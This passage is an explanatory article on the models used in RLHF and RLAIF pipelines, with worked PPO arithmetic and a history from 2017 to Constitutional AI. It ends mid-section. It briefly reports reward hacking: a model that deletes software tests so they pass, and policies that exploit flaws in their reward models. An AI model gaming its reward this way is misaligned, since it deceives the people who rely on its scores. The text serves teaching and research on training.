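# The models used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and how the set differs from RLHF

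## What is trained, and what counts as a model in memory

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another language model's judgments of response quality, in place of the human judgments used in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the name. The researchers used a language model to judge which of two responses was less harmful, but kept human judgments for helpfulness.

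Both methods use several large neural networks. The number depends on the stage of training and on what counts as a model.

### Policy, episode and reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities, and training changes these weights.

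In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a function that gives, for each situation, a probability for each possible action. A language model already has this form. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the actions are the tokens. "Policy" in what follows means the language model that RL is training. The probability it gives to a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

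π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore had a probability of 0.18.

The rest of the RL vocabulary carries over with some changes, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains by comparison with ordinary RL. In his simple example of ordinary RL, a thermostat switches a heater on or off, the room warms or cools, and the next decision starts from the new temperature. With a language model, one prompt and one response usually make up a complete episode, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. The reward is a single number for the entire response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used this setup, with each episode consisting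 of a random customer prompt, the policy's response and a reward.

A 300-token response receives a single number as its reward, at the end, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. The RL algorithm has to divide the credit among the tokens. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used in InstructGPT, does this with an extra network, the critic, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. Whatever the method, training makes a response's tokens more probable if the response did better than expected and less probable if it did worse.

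Unlike the thermostat, which starts out switching at random, a language model can already write when RL begins. It is usually an SFT model, meaning it has had supervised fine-tuning on example responses. RL can damage the abilities it already has, which is one reason RLHF keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. This deduction is called the KL penalty.

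### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but people can compare two answers. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind RLHF is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The preferred response in a pair may also be wrong, because it only has to be better than the other one.

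A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has compared. To build one, engineers take a language model, remove the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and put in its place a small layer that produces one number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y on prompt x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

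P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. With y_w for the response that won the comparison and y_l for the one that lost, the loss on a single pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) about 0.27, and the loss about 1.31. If the scores were equal, the model would give each response a 50% chance of winning, and the loss would be about 0.69. Gradient descent reduces the loss by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the gradient on the scores is larger when they are reversed.

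Lambert points out that adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own example responses averaged 0.

The formula also has no term for who labeled a pair, so it applies equally to pairs labeled by a language model and pairs labeled by a contractor. The first version of RLAIF could therefore leave the later steps of RLHF unchanged.

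A learned score has errors, and RL is fairly efficient at finding them. In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without getting better at the task. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* gives the example of a model that earns reward when software tests pass, so it deletes the tests. Bai and colleagues saw a milder form in their own over-trained models, which added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to limit this kind of over-optimization.

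### Roles, weights and loaded copies

People use "model" to mean a role, a set of weights or a copy on hardware, and most mistakes in counting models come from confusing these meanings.

A role is a job in the training process, such as policy, reference model, reward model, critic or labeler (the language model that compares responses in RLAIF). A set of weights, often called a checkpoint, is a particular collection of numbers that can be stored in a file on disk. A loaded copy is those numbers in the memory of one or more processors, ready to run, and only loaded copies take up that memory.

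One set of weights can fill two roles. In InstructGPT, the SFT model was both the initial policy and the reference for the KL penalty. The first RL update changes the policy's weights but not the reference model's, so the system needs both from then on. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), includes an experiment on helpful dialogue in which the initial policy and the model that scored the responses were the same checkpoint. Their weights also diverged as soon as training began, since the scoring model stayed fixed.

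Many training systems also keep two copies of the policy, because generating responses quickly and computing gradients place different demands on software. After every update, they send the new weights from the training copy to the generation copy. The two copies still count as one policy when comparing RLAIF with RLHF.

The four models do not have to be the same size. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion weights, but Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-weight reward models, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The critic started from the reward model's weights, so it was also that size. Four models can therefore take much less than four times the policy's memory.

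### Frozen and trained

A frozen model only runs forward, taking in text and producing probabilities or a score. It needs memory for its weights and for the intermediate values of the computation in progress.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. The system must keep intermediate results from the forward run, work backward through the network to find the gradient (for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes), and then use an optimizer to turn the gradients into new weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, also stores two running averages for every weight. A model being trained therefore needs several times the memory of a frozen model of the same size, so the split between frozen and trained models can matter more than the total number.

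A model is frozen if its weights do not change during a given stage, even if it was trained earlier. A reward model, for example, is trained in its own stage and then frozen while the policy learns from it. The reference model was also trained earlier.

Frozen models can still be slow. A reward model scores a finished response in one forward pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict needs one for each token it writes. If that happens during RL, the policy's next update has to wait or use older data.

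### Stages of the pipeline, phases of a round

The whole pipeline has four stages. Ouyang and colleagues count three steps, because they treat labeling and reward-model training as one.

| Stage | What happens | Models at work | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A pretrained model learns from example responses | The model that will become the policy | That model's |
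| Labeling | The SFT model writes several responses per prompt; people (RLHF) or a labeler (RLAIF) compare them | SFT model, plus the labeler in RLAIF | None |
| Reward-model training | The reward model learns to predict the comparisons | Reward model | The reward model's |
| RL | The policy responds to prompts and learns from the scores | Policy, reference model, reward model, critic | The policy's and the critic's |

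Each stage passes checkpoints and datasets to the next as files. Once the comparisons are on disk, the reward model can learn from them without the labeler running. Bai and colleagues write that after labeling, the rest of their pipeline "is exactly the same as RLHF".

Unlike the other stages, the RL stage proceeds in rounds, each with two phases. In the collection phase, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. No weights change during this phase. In the update phase, the system takes one or more gradient steps on that batch, changing the policy and, if there is one, the critic. The next round starts with the updated policy. Lambert describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches.

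The two divisions are easy to confuse because both place scoring before learning. The labeler compares responses in an earlier stage, perhaps days before RL starts and on other machines. The reward model scores responses in the collection phase of every round, so it must be available throughout RL.

Real pipelines are more complicated than the table shows. Ouyang and colleagues note that after RL, a team can collect comparisons on the improved policy and train a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from SFT models. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of such training, and some developers train separate specialists and then merge their skills into one model. A labeler may therefore be used several times, but if it is used only between RL runs, the list of models inside each run doesn't change.

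Canonical RLAIF, in which AI labels train a reward model, uses the same four models in its RL stage as RLHF with PPO: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic. A fifth model, the labeler, produces its labels before RL begins, so it need not be in memory during that stage. Some later methods add a language-model judge to the RL loop, and others remove the reward model, the critic or the reference model.

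## 2017 to 2022: the four models of RLHF and one round of training

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind assembled the four models of RLHF in stages. They trained a policy on a learned reward in 2017, added a frozen reference model in 2019 when they began training language models, and gave the critic its own network in 2020. InstructGPT used the same four models in 2022.

### 2017: a policy and a learned reward

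In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. None of the networks was a language model. They wanted to teach behaviors that people can recognize but can't easily put into a formula, such as a backflip. A person could in principle have scored everything the policy did, but RL on such tasks takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people score that much would have been far too expensive.

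The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and then scored all the behavior that nobody had watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

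The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards while people compared clips of its behavior and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The reward model therefore kept changing as the policy learned from it, whereas most later RLHF freezes the reward model before training the policy. To predict rewards, the researchers averaged the outputs of several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons.

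The Atari runs also had a critic, because the researchers used advantage actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm that includes one. They had no reference model, because their policies started from random weights and had no earlier abilities to lose.

### 2019: a frozen language model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, contractors chose the best of four responses. The policy and the reward model started from the same language model, but the reward model had a new last layer.

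Starting from a working language model created a new problem. The reward model first learns from text that the original model wrote. If RL pushes the policy toward very different text, the reward model has to score responses unlike any it has seen, and its scores there may mean little. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

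R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a response twice the probability that the reference model does, and β is 0.1, the response's reward falls by about 0.07, because the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. If the policy gives it half the probability, the reward rises by the same amount. The average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

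Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near text that the reward model can score and to favor variety over one repeated answer. In the style tasks, contractors judged only the style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic.

The formula also has a known best solution. With a penalty of strength β, the policy with the highest expected reward is:

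π_best(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy under RL with a KL penalty is thus a reweighted version of the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes response A ten times as probable as response B, and β is 0.1. If the reward model scores B higher by 0.1, B's weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the best policy still makes A nearly 4 times as probable as B. If B scores higher by 0.5, the factor is about 148, and the best policy makes B about 15 times as probable as A. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum in a test with a known reward and found that their trained policies fell well short of it after two million responses, although longer training closed most of the gap.

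### 2020: a critic with its own weights

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries of Reddit posts and used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. The paper lists separating the policy and critic among its changes to Ziegler and colleagues' method.

When a policy and a critic share a network, every correction to the critic's predictions also changes weights that the policy uses to generate text. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks to keep these corrections from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training. They started the critic from the reward model's weights, a natural choice because the critic has to predict from an unfinished response roughly what score the reward model will give the finished one. The policy, reward model and critic were all the same size.

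People preferred the 1.3-billion-weight policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised learning. This compares RLHF as a whole with supervised learning, so it doesn't measure how much the separate critic contributed.

### 2022: InstructGPT, with a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues kept these four models and trained policies of three sizes on the varied requests of OpenAI's customers.

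| Model | Number of weights | Starting weights | During RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion | SFT model of that size | Trained |
| Reference model | Same as the policy | The same SFT model | Frozen |
| Reward model | 6 billion | GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets | Frozen |
| Critic | 6 billion | The reward model | Trained |

According to the paper's main text, the reward model started from the SFT model, but the appendix, which describes the final version, gives a 6-billion-weight GPT-3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as question answering. The researchers say they made this choice mostly for historical reasons and report similar results when starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3.

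All three policy sizes used the same 6-billion-weight reward model. A 175-billion-weight reward model could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons, but its training was unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have greatly increased the computation in RL. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-weight reward models led to equally strong policies. Using one size throughout made it easier to see the effect of a larger policy.

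The four models in the largest run had about 362 billion weights in total, compared with 700 billion if all had been the size of the policy. In the smallest run, by contrast, the reward model and critic had most of the weights, 12 billion of 14.6 billion.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), published by Anthropic eight months before *Constitutional AI*, reports evidence that larger reward models, up to 52 billion weights, are harder for a policy to exploit than smaller ones. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies on the first model's scores and checked the responses with the second. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model gave higher scores than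 the second, which means that the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to the model it had trained on.

Both findings can be true. A 6-billion-parameter reward model may be enough for a run that stops early, while a larger one may matter more as training pushes the policy toward higher scores.

### The collection phase

A PPO round in InstructGPT began with 512 prompts that had no labels or human-written answers. The policy wrote one response to each, and the system stored the natural logarithm of the probability the policy had given each token it sampled. Software uses these log-probabilities because they turn a long product of small numbers into a sum.

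Once a response is complete, the other three models process it. The reward model gives the whole response one score. The reference model computes its own log-probability for each token the policy generated. The critic predicts a value at each token from the text before it. None of the three uses another's output, so they can run in any order or at the same time.

The rest of the phase is arithmetic. Each token gets a reward, which consists of its own share of the KL penalty and, on the last token, the reward model's score:

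reward_t = −β [log π_old(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)], plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. "Old" refers to the policy at the time it generated the response. Over a whole response, these token rewards add up to exactly the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

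The return at a token is the sum of its reward and all later ones. In many RL problems, later rewards count for less, through a discount. InstructGPT had none, and Lambert describes this as normal for language models, because the aim is a good complete response. The advantage is the return minus the critic's value:

return_t = reward_t + reward_(t+1) + … + reward_T

advantage_t = return_t − value_t

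Suppose the policy generates a three-token response, the reward model scores it 1.0, and β is 0.1. The log-ratios between the policy and the reference model are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the first token was about 1.22 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the second was equally probable, and the third was about 1.65 times as probable. The critic's values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

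| Token | Log-ratio | KL deduction | Score | Reward | Return | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | none | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The first token's return is −0.02 + 0 + 0.95 = 0.93. All three advantages are positive because the response did better than the critic predicted, so the update will make all three tokens more probable. The third token has the smallest advantage, even though the score arrives there, because the critic's prediction was already 0.9 by then and the actual return was only slightly higher.

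If the score had been 0.4, the returns would have been 0.33, 0.35 and 0.35, and the advantages −0.17, −0.25 and −0.55. The third token would then have received most of the penalty, because the critic still predicted a good result just before it.

These figures use the simplest setting of generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO usually uses to compute advantages. GAE first computes the surprise at each token, which is the token's reward plus the next value minus the current value. In the example, the surprises are −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08, 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05. The last calculation has no next value because no token follows. A token's advantage is its own surprise plus λ times the next token's surprise, λ² times the one after that, and so on, where λ is a number from 0 to 1.

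With λ at 1, each token's advantage is its own surprise plus all the later ones, which gives the 0.43, 0.35 and 0.05 in the table. With λ at 0, each token keeps only its own surprise, and the advantages are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.05. Raising λ makes the advantages depend more on how the response turned out, which involves a lot of chance, and less on the critic's predictions, which may be wrong.

### The update phase

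Only the policy and the critic change in this phase. The reward model and reference model do not run again until the next round, because their outputs are already in the stored data.

Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses at random into eight minibatches of 64 and took one gradient step on each. They trained on 256,000 responses, or about 500 rounds and 4,000 steps. They had about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch instead of one, and Bai and colleagues made between one and four, with more passes typically giving more stable results.

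Taking several steps on one batch saves generation time, but it means that after the first step the policy in training is no longer quite the policy that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

ratio_t = π_now(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

The ratio's numerator is the token's probability under the current weights, which the policy recomputes for every minibatch. The denominator is the token's probability under the old policy, calculated from the stored log-probability. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the current policy choosing the token more or less often than the old one did.

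Maximizing that product without a limit would lead to very large policy updates, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO. Its main objective, which training tries to make as large as possible on average over all tokens, therefore includes a clip:

objective_t = min( ratio_t × advantage_t, clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Both InstructGPT and the April 2022 Anthropic models used an ε of 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

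The first token of the example has an advantage of 0.43. If its stored probability was 0.50 and earlier minibatches have raised the token's probability to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1, which is within the limits, so the gradient keeps pushing the probability up. If they have raised it to 0.65 instead, the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is then 1.3 × 0.43 = 0.559, and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.43 = 0.516. The minimum is the clipped product, which no longer depends on the weights, so this token contributes no gradient.

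The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If earlier minibatches lowered the probability to 0.35, the ratio is 0.7, the plain product is 0.301 and the clipped product is 0.344. The minimum is the plain product, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. PPO therefore still corrects a change in the wrong direction, even though it stops rewarding one that has already gone far enough in the right direction. The clip doesn't strictly limit this token's probability, because gradients from other tokens can still raise it past 0.60.

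*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a way to approximate TRPO with less computation. TRPO is an older algorithm that also limits each update, and Christiano and colleagues had used it for their simulated robots.

The critic learns in the same loop. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the critic's basic loss as the squared difference between the critic's value and a target. With the returns as targets, the errors in the example are 0.43, 0.35 and 0.05, the same as the advantages, and training raises all three values. If the policy writes a similar response in a later round, the critic's values will be closer to the outcome and the advantages will be smaller.

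### Why the old policy is not a fifth model

In Lambert's description, the old policy in PPO is the policy that collected the data. Papers on PPO write it with the same kind of symbol as the current policy and the reference model, but the system doesn't need to keep it as another network. Its weights are identical to the current policy's when the update phase begins. After that, PPO needs only the probabilities the old policy gave to the tokens in the batch, which the system has already stored. InstructGPT limited responses to about 1,000 tokens, so a batch of 512 responses had at most about half a million of these probabilities, while the largest policy had 175 billion weights.

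In the first minibatch of a round, every ratio is 1, apart from small numerical differences, so the clip has no effect. The ratios move away from 1 over later minibatches. When the next round starts, the updated policy generates new responses, the system stores their log-probabilities, and the ratios return to 1.

The reference model also gives one log-probability for each token, but the system can't reuse these in this way, because every round brings new responses and the frozen network has to run on each of them. PPO uses the ratio to the old policy, which covers a few gradient steps, to limit one update. The ratio to the reference model covers all the training since RL began, and its effect comes through the reward. By round 400, a policy may be far from the reference model while its ratio to the old policy is still close to 1.

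For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also stored a running average of the policy's weights during RL, which smooths out the fluctuations of single updates. The average is the same size as the policy, but it doesn't write or score responses during a round, so it doesn't fill a separate role.

### What goes wrong without each model

The policy is the product of the whole process, so only the other three are candidates for removal.

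Without a reward model, people would have to score the responses. For InstructGPT, contractors would have had to score 512 new responses before each of the 500 updates, while the processors were idle. For comparison, their rankings for the reward model covered about 33,000 training prompts in total.

The sign of the reward also matters, because RL can optimize the wrong reward as effectively as the right one. Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that a bug in the 2019 GPT-2 work once flipped the sign, and the resulting model wrote natural text with negative sentiment.

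Without a reference model, nothing in the reward keeps the policy near its starting point. As β approaches 0 in the formula for the best policy, all the probability moves to the response that the reward model scores highest, even if that response is strange. Ziegler and colleagues saw the beginning of this effect when they used a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Policies that they allowed to move further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

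It is less clear how much penalty a run needs. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, and their first models still got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension. They reversed most of this decline by mixing in further training on GPT-3's original data, using eight times as many examples as there were RL responses. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the deduction stayed below 0.1. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. But in these same runs the two reward models began to give different scores, so near-zero penalties did coincide with over-optimization.

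Bai and colleagues still found the reference model useful for measuring how far the policy had moved. During much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's divergence from the reference model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. They suggested that this pattern could help predict how far a policy must move to reach a given score.

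Training can work without a critic, but it is noisier. In the worked example, the raw returns of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95 would push all three tokens up about equally. The problem is worse for prompts that are easy to answer well. If nearly every response scores about 2, even a below-average one that scores 1.8 gets a strong push upward, and the policy learns which responses are better only from small differences between large pushes. Subtracting a predicted reward removes most of what the responses' scores have in common. Lambert explains that a baseline that depends only on the text so far reduces the gradient's variance without changing its average. Any reasonable prediction of the reward can therefore serve as a baseline, and later methods replaced the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

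### Where people enter

People compare responses, and the reward model is trained on their comparisons. None of these systems used a person's judgment directly as the policy's reward, and in InstructGPT the contractors had finished their rankings before the RL run that used them.

Earlier systems collected human labels while RL ran. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues sent the current policy's responses to contractors throughout training. The researchers trained the reward model once before RL and 19 more times during it, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. If the contractors fell behind schedule, RL paused until they caught up.

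Continuously refreshing the labels was meant to prevent staleness, the mismatch that arises when a reward model comes from an earlier policy than the one in training. On style tasks, people liked the policies trained with and without refreshed labels about equally. On summaries, they preferred the policy with refreshed labels about 65% of the time over one whose labels all came from the original model. But the researchers also found that a bug in any part stopped the whole system, that parts were hard to test separately, and that they often discovered careless labeling only after the reward model had learned from it. This damaged the summaries, which the policies mostly made by copying whole sentences. Contractors preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, probably because copying is quick to check.

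Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. A team collects comparisons, trains a reward model, freezes it, runs RL and then collects comparisons of the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues used this method for summarization, which gave them time to train and monitor the labelers who compared the summaries. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

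The same papers also contain experiments without human judgment. To test their method cheaply, Ziegler and colleagues had the review classifier choose the preferred response, trained a reward model on those choices, and compared the outcome with RL directly on the classifier's score. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the reward model worked nearly as well as the direct score. But the classifier was a poor stand-in for human judges on the real task, since people comparing stories preferred a policy trained on human choices to the classifier's policy 77% of the time.

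Bai and colleagues repeated the batch cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks, refreshing the human comparisons, reward models and policies. In each cycle, crowdworkers chatted with the researchers' best policies and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their earlier data, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. They called this "online" training, but noted that they trained a new model in each cycle instead of updating the same one. They collected 22,000 new comparisons this way, all about helpfulness.

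The researchers expected the refresh to help most with the best responses. A reward model trained on few excellent responses can't reliably tell them apart, and a well-trained policy produces mostly excellent ones. RL also tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so the researchers showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied. The final reward model matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the earliest models but only 67% of those from the refreshed policies, so the choices had become harder.

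Within a cycle, RL ran without people, and a language model wrote most of the prompts. For their main runs, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 that the language model wrote in the same style.

To check that the refreshed data was better, not just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-weight policies with identical settings but different reward models. The first reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage, and the second on the same number drawn equally from the early, middle and refreshed data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The test controlled for the amount of data but not for the people who supplied it, and Bai and colleagues thought that their crowdworkers had probably improved at the task during the project.

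## December 2022: Constitutional AI adds a labeler before RL

Anthropic's April 2022 assistant learned from human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with a language model's. People guided the model's judgments by writing a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples that showed the model the task's format.

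One motive was to save time when a team changes its mind about what counts as good behavior. With AI labels, it can rewrite a principle and run the labeler again instead of collecting new human labels. Another motive was to reduce evasiveness, since assistants trained on human harmlessness labels were often evasive. The researchers traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, one such model replied only "I'm sorry. I won't respond". A model trained with AI labels objected to the wording and then discussed affordable housing, shelters and treatment.

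### The models at each stage

The paper's "feedback model" is the labeler, and its "preference model" is the reward model. Two other models come earlier in the pipeline. The helpful RLHF model is an assistant the researchers had already trained on human helpfulness labels alone. They fine-tuned SL-CAI on the helpful model's revised answers, and SL-CAI later becomes the policy.

| Stage | Helpful RLHF model | SL-CAI model | Labeler | Reward model | Reference model and critic | Same stage in RLHF |
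|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Generating | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | People write example responses |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Absent | Trained | Absent | Absent | Absent | SFT model trained |
| Writing response pairs | Absent | Generating | Absent | Absent | Absent | SFT model generating |
| Labeling | Absent | Absent | Labeling | Absent | Absent | People labeling |
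| Reward-model training | Absent | Absent | Absent | Trained | Absent | Reward model trained |
| RL | Absent | Generating and trained, as the policy | Absent | Frozen | Reference frozen, critic trained (both inferred) | Policy generating and trained, reward model and reference frozen, critic trained |

The labeling row covers only the harmlessness comparisons, because people labeled the helpfulness comparisons in both methods. In a variant with written reasoning, the helpful RLHF model also does the labeling.

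### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI starts from a helpful RLHF model, produced by a complete RLHF run. That run used its own reward model, trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The helpful RLHF model follows instructions, including harmful ones.

Bai and colleagues gave this model prompts from red teaming, in which crowdworkers try to provoke a language model into harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The software then adds an instruction to identify what was harmful in that answer, and the model writes a critique. Next, the software adds an instruction to rewrite the answer, and the model writes a revision that calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The critiques are ordinary text, unrelated to the critic in PPO.

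A revised answer has the same format as the original, so the process can repeat. The researchers ran it four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. They had 42,496 red-team prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a pretrained model given some examples. Four revisions for each of these 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 responses. To preserve helpfulness, they also sampled two ordinary responses to each of 135,296 human-written requests for help.

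They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had no assistant training, on both sets of responses in a single pass. This produced SL-CAI.

The critiques may matter less than the stage's name suggests. In the samples the researchers read, critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques because written reasons might make the process easier to inspect. The number of principles had little effect on how harmless the revisions were, although the researchers expected more principles to make the revisions more varied.

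Variety helps because RL can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. If a policy almost never declines a harmful request with an explanation, RL has few such answers to make more probable. The supervised stage makes them common before RL begins, which should also shorten the RL run. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the model after the supervised stage alone (SL-CAI) was more harmless than the helpful RLHF model but less harmless than a model trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either.

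### Response pairs and the labeler

SL-CAI next wrote two responses to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. The researchers used SL-CAI because it would also be the starting policy in RL, so the policy's first responses would resemble the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match would improve the results, but they didn't compare SL-CAI's pairs with pairs from another model.

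The match holds only early in RL. After that, the reward model becomes stale, as it does with human labels. The December paper suggests refreshing the AI labels, as the April project did with its human labels. This would automate the whole cycle, but the paper leaves it to future work.

The labeler was usually a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Its input contained solved examples, the conversation, a principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers picked the principle at random from a second list of 16, written for comparisons. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another is to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy. The researchers needed only the probabilities that the labeler assigned to the two answers, so it didn't have to write anything.

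Before relying on these labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could recognize the better of two responses. They already had 221 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. In April, their best reward model chose the preferred response in 86% of these, and they cited another group's finding that people averaged 75%. By December, models scored well above 90%, so the researchers wrote 217 harder comparisons, including some in which a harmless but evasive answer should rank lower.

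On the combined set of 438 pairs, pretrained models improved with size, and the larger ones improved further when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion weights would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest labelers in the paper had 52 billion weights, so they were probably just below that level. Anthropic staff had decided which answers were right, so the test measured agreement with them, and other people might have ranked some pairs differently.

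### From answer probabilities to soft labels

Suppose the labeler gives (A) a probability of 0.06 and (B) a probability of 0.02, with the rest spread over other possible continuations. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. These normalized probabilities are a soft label. A hard label would show only that the labeler preferred (A).

The reward model can learn from a soft label with a small change to the loss used for human comparisons. Let p be the labeler's probability for A, and let Δ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B:

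loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

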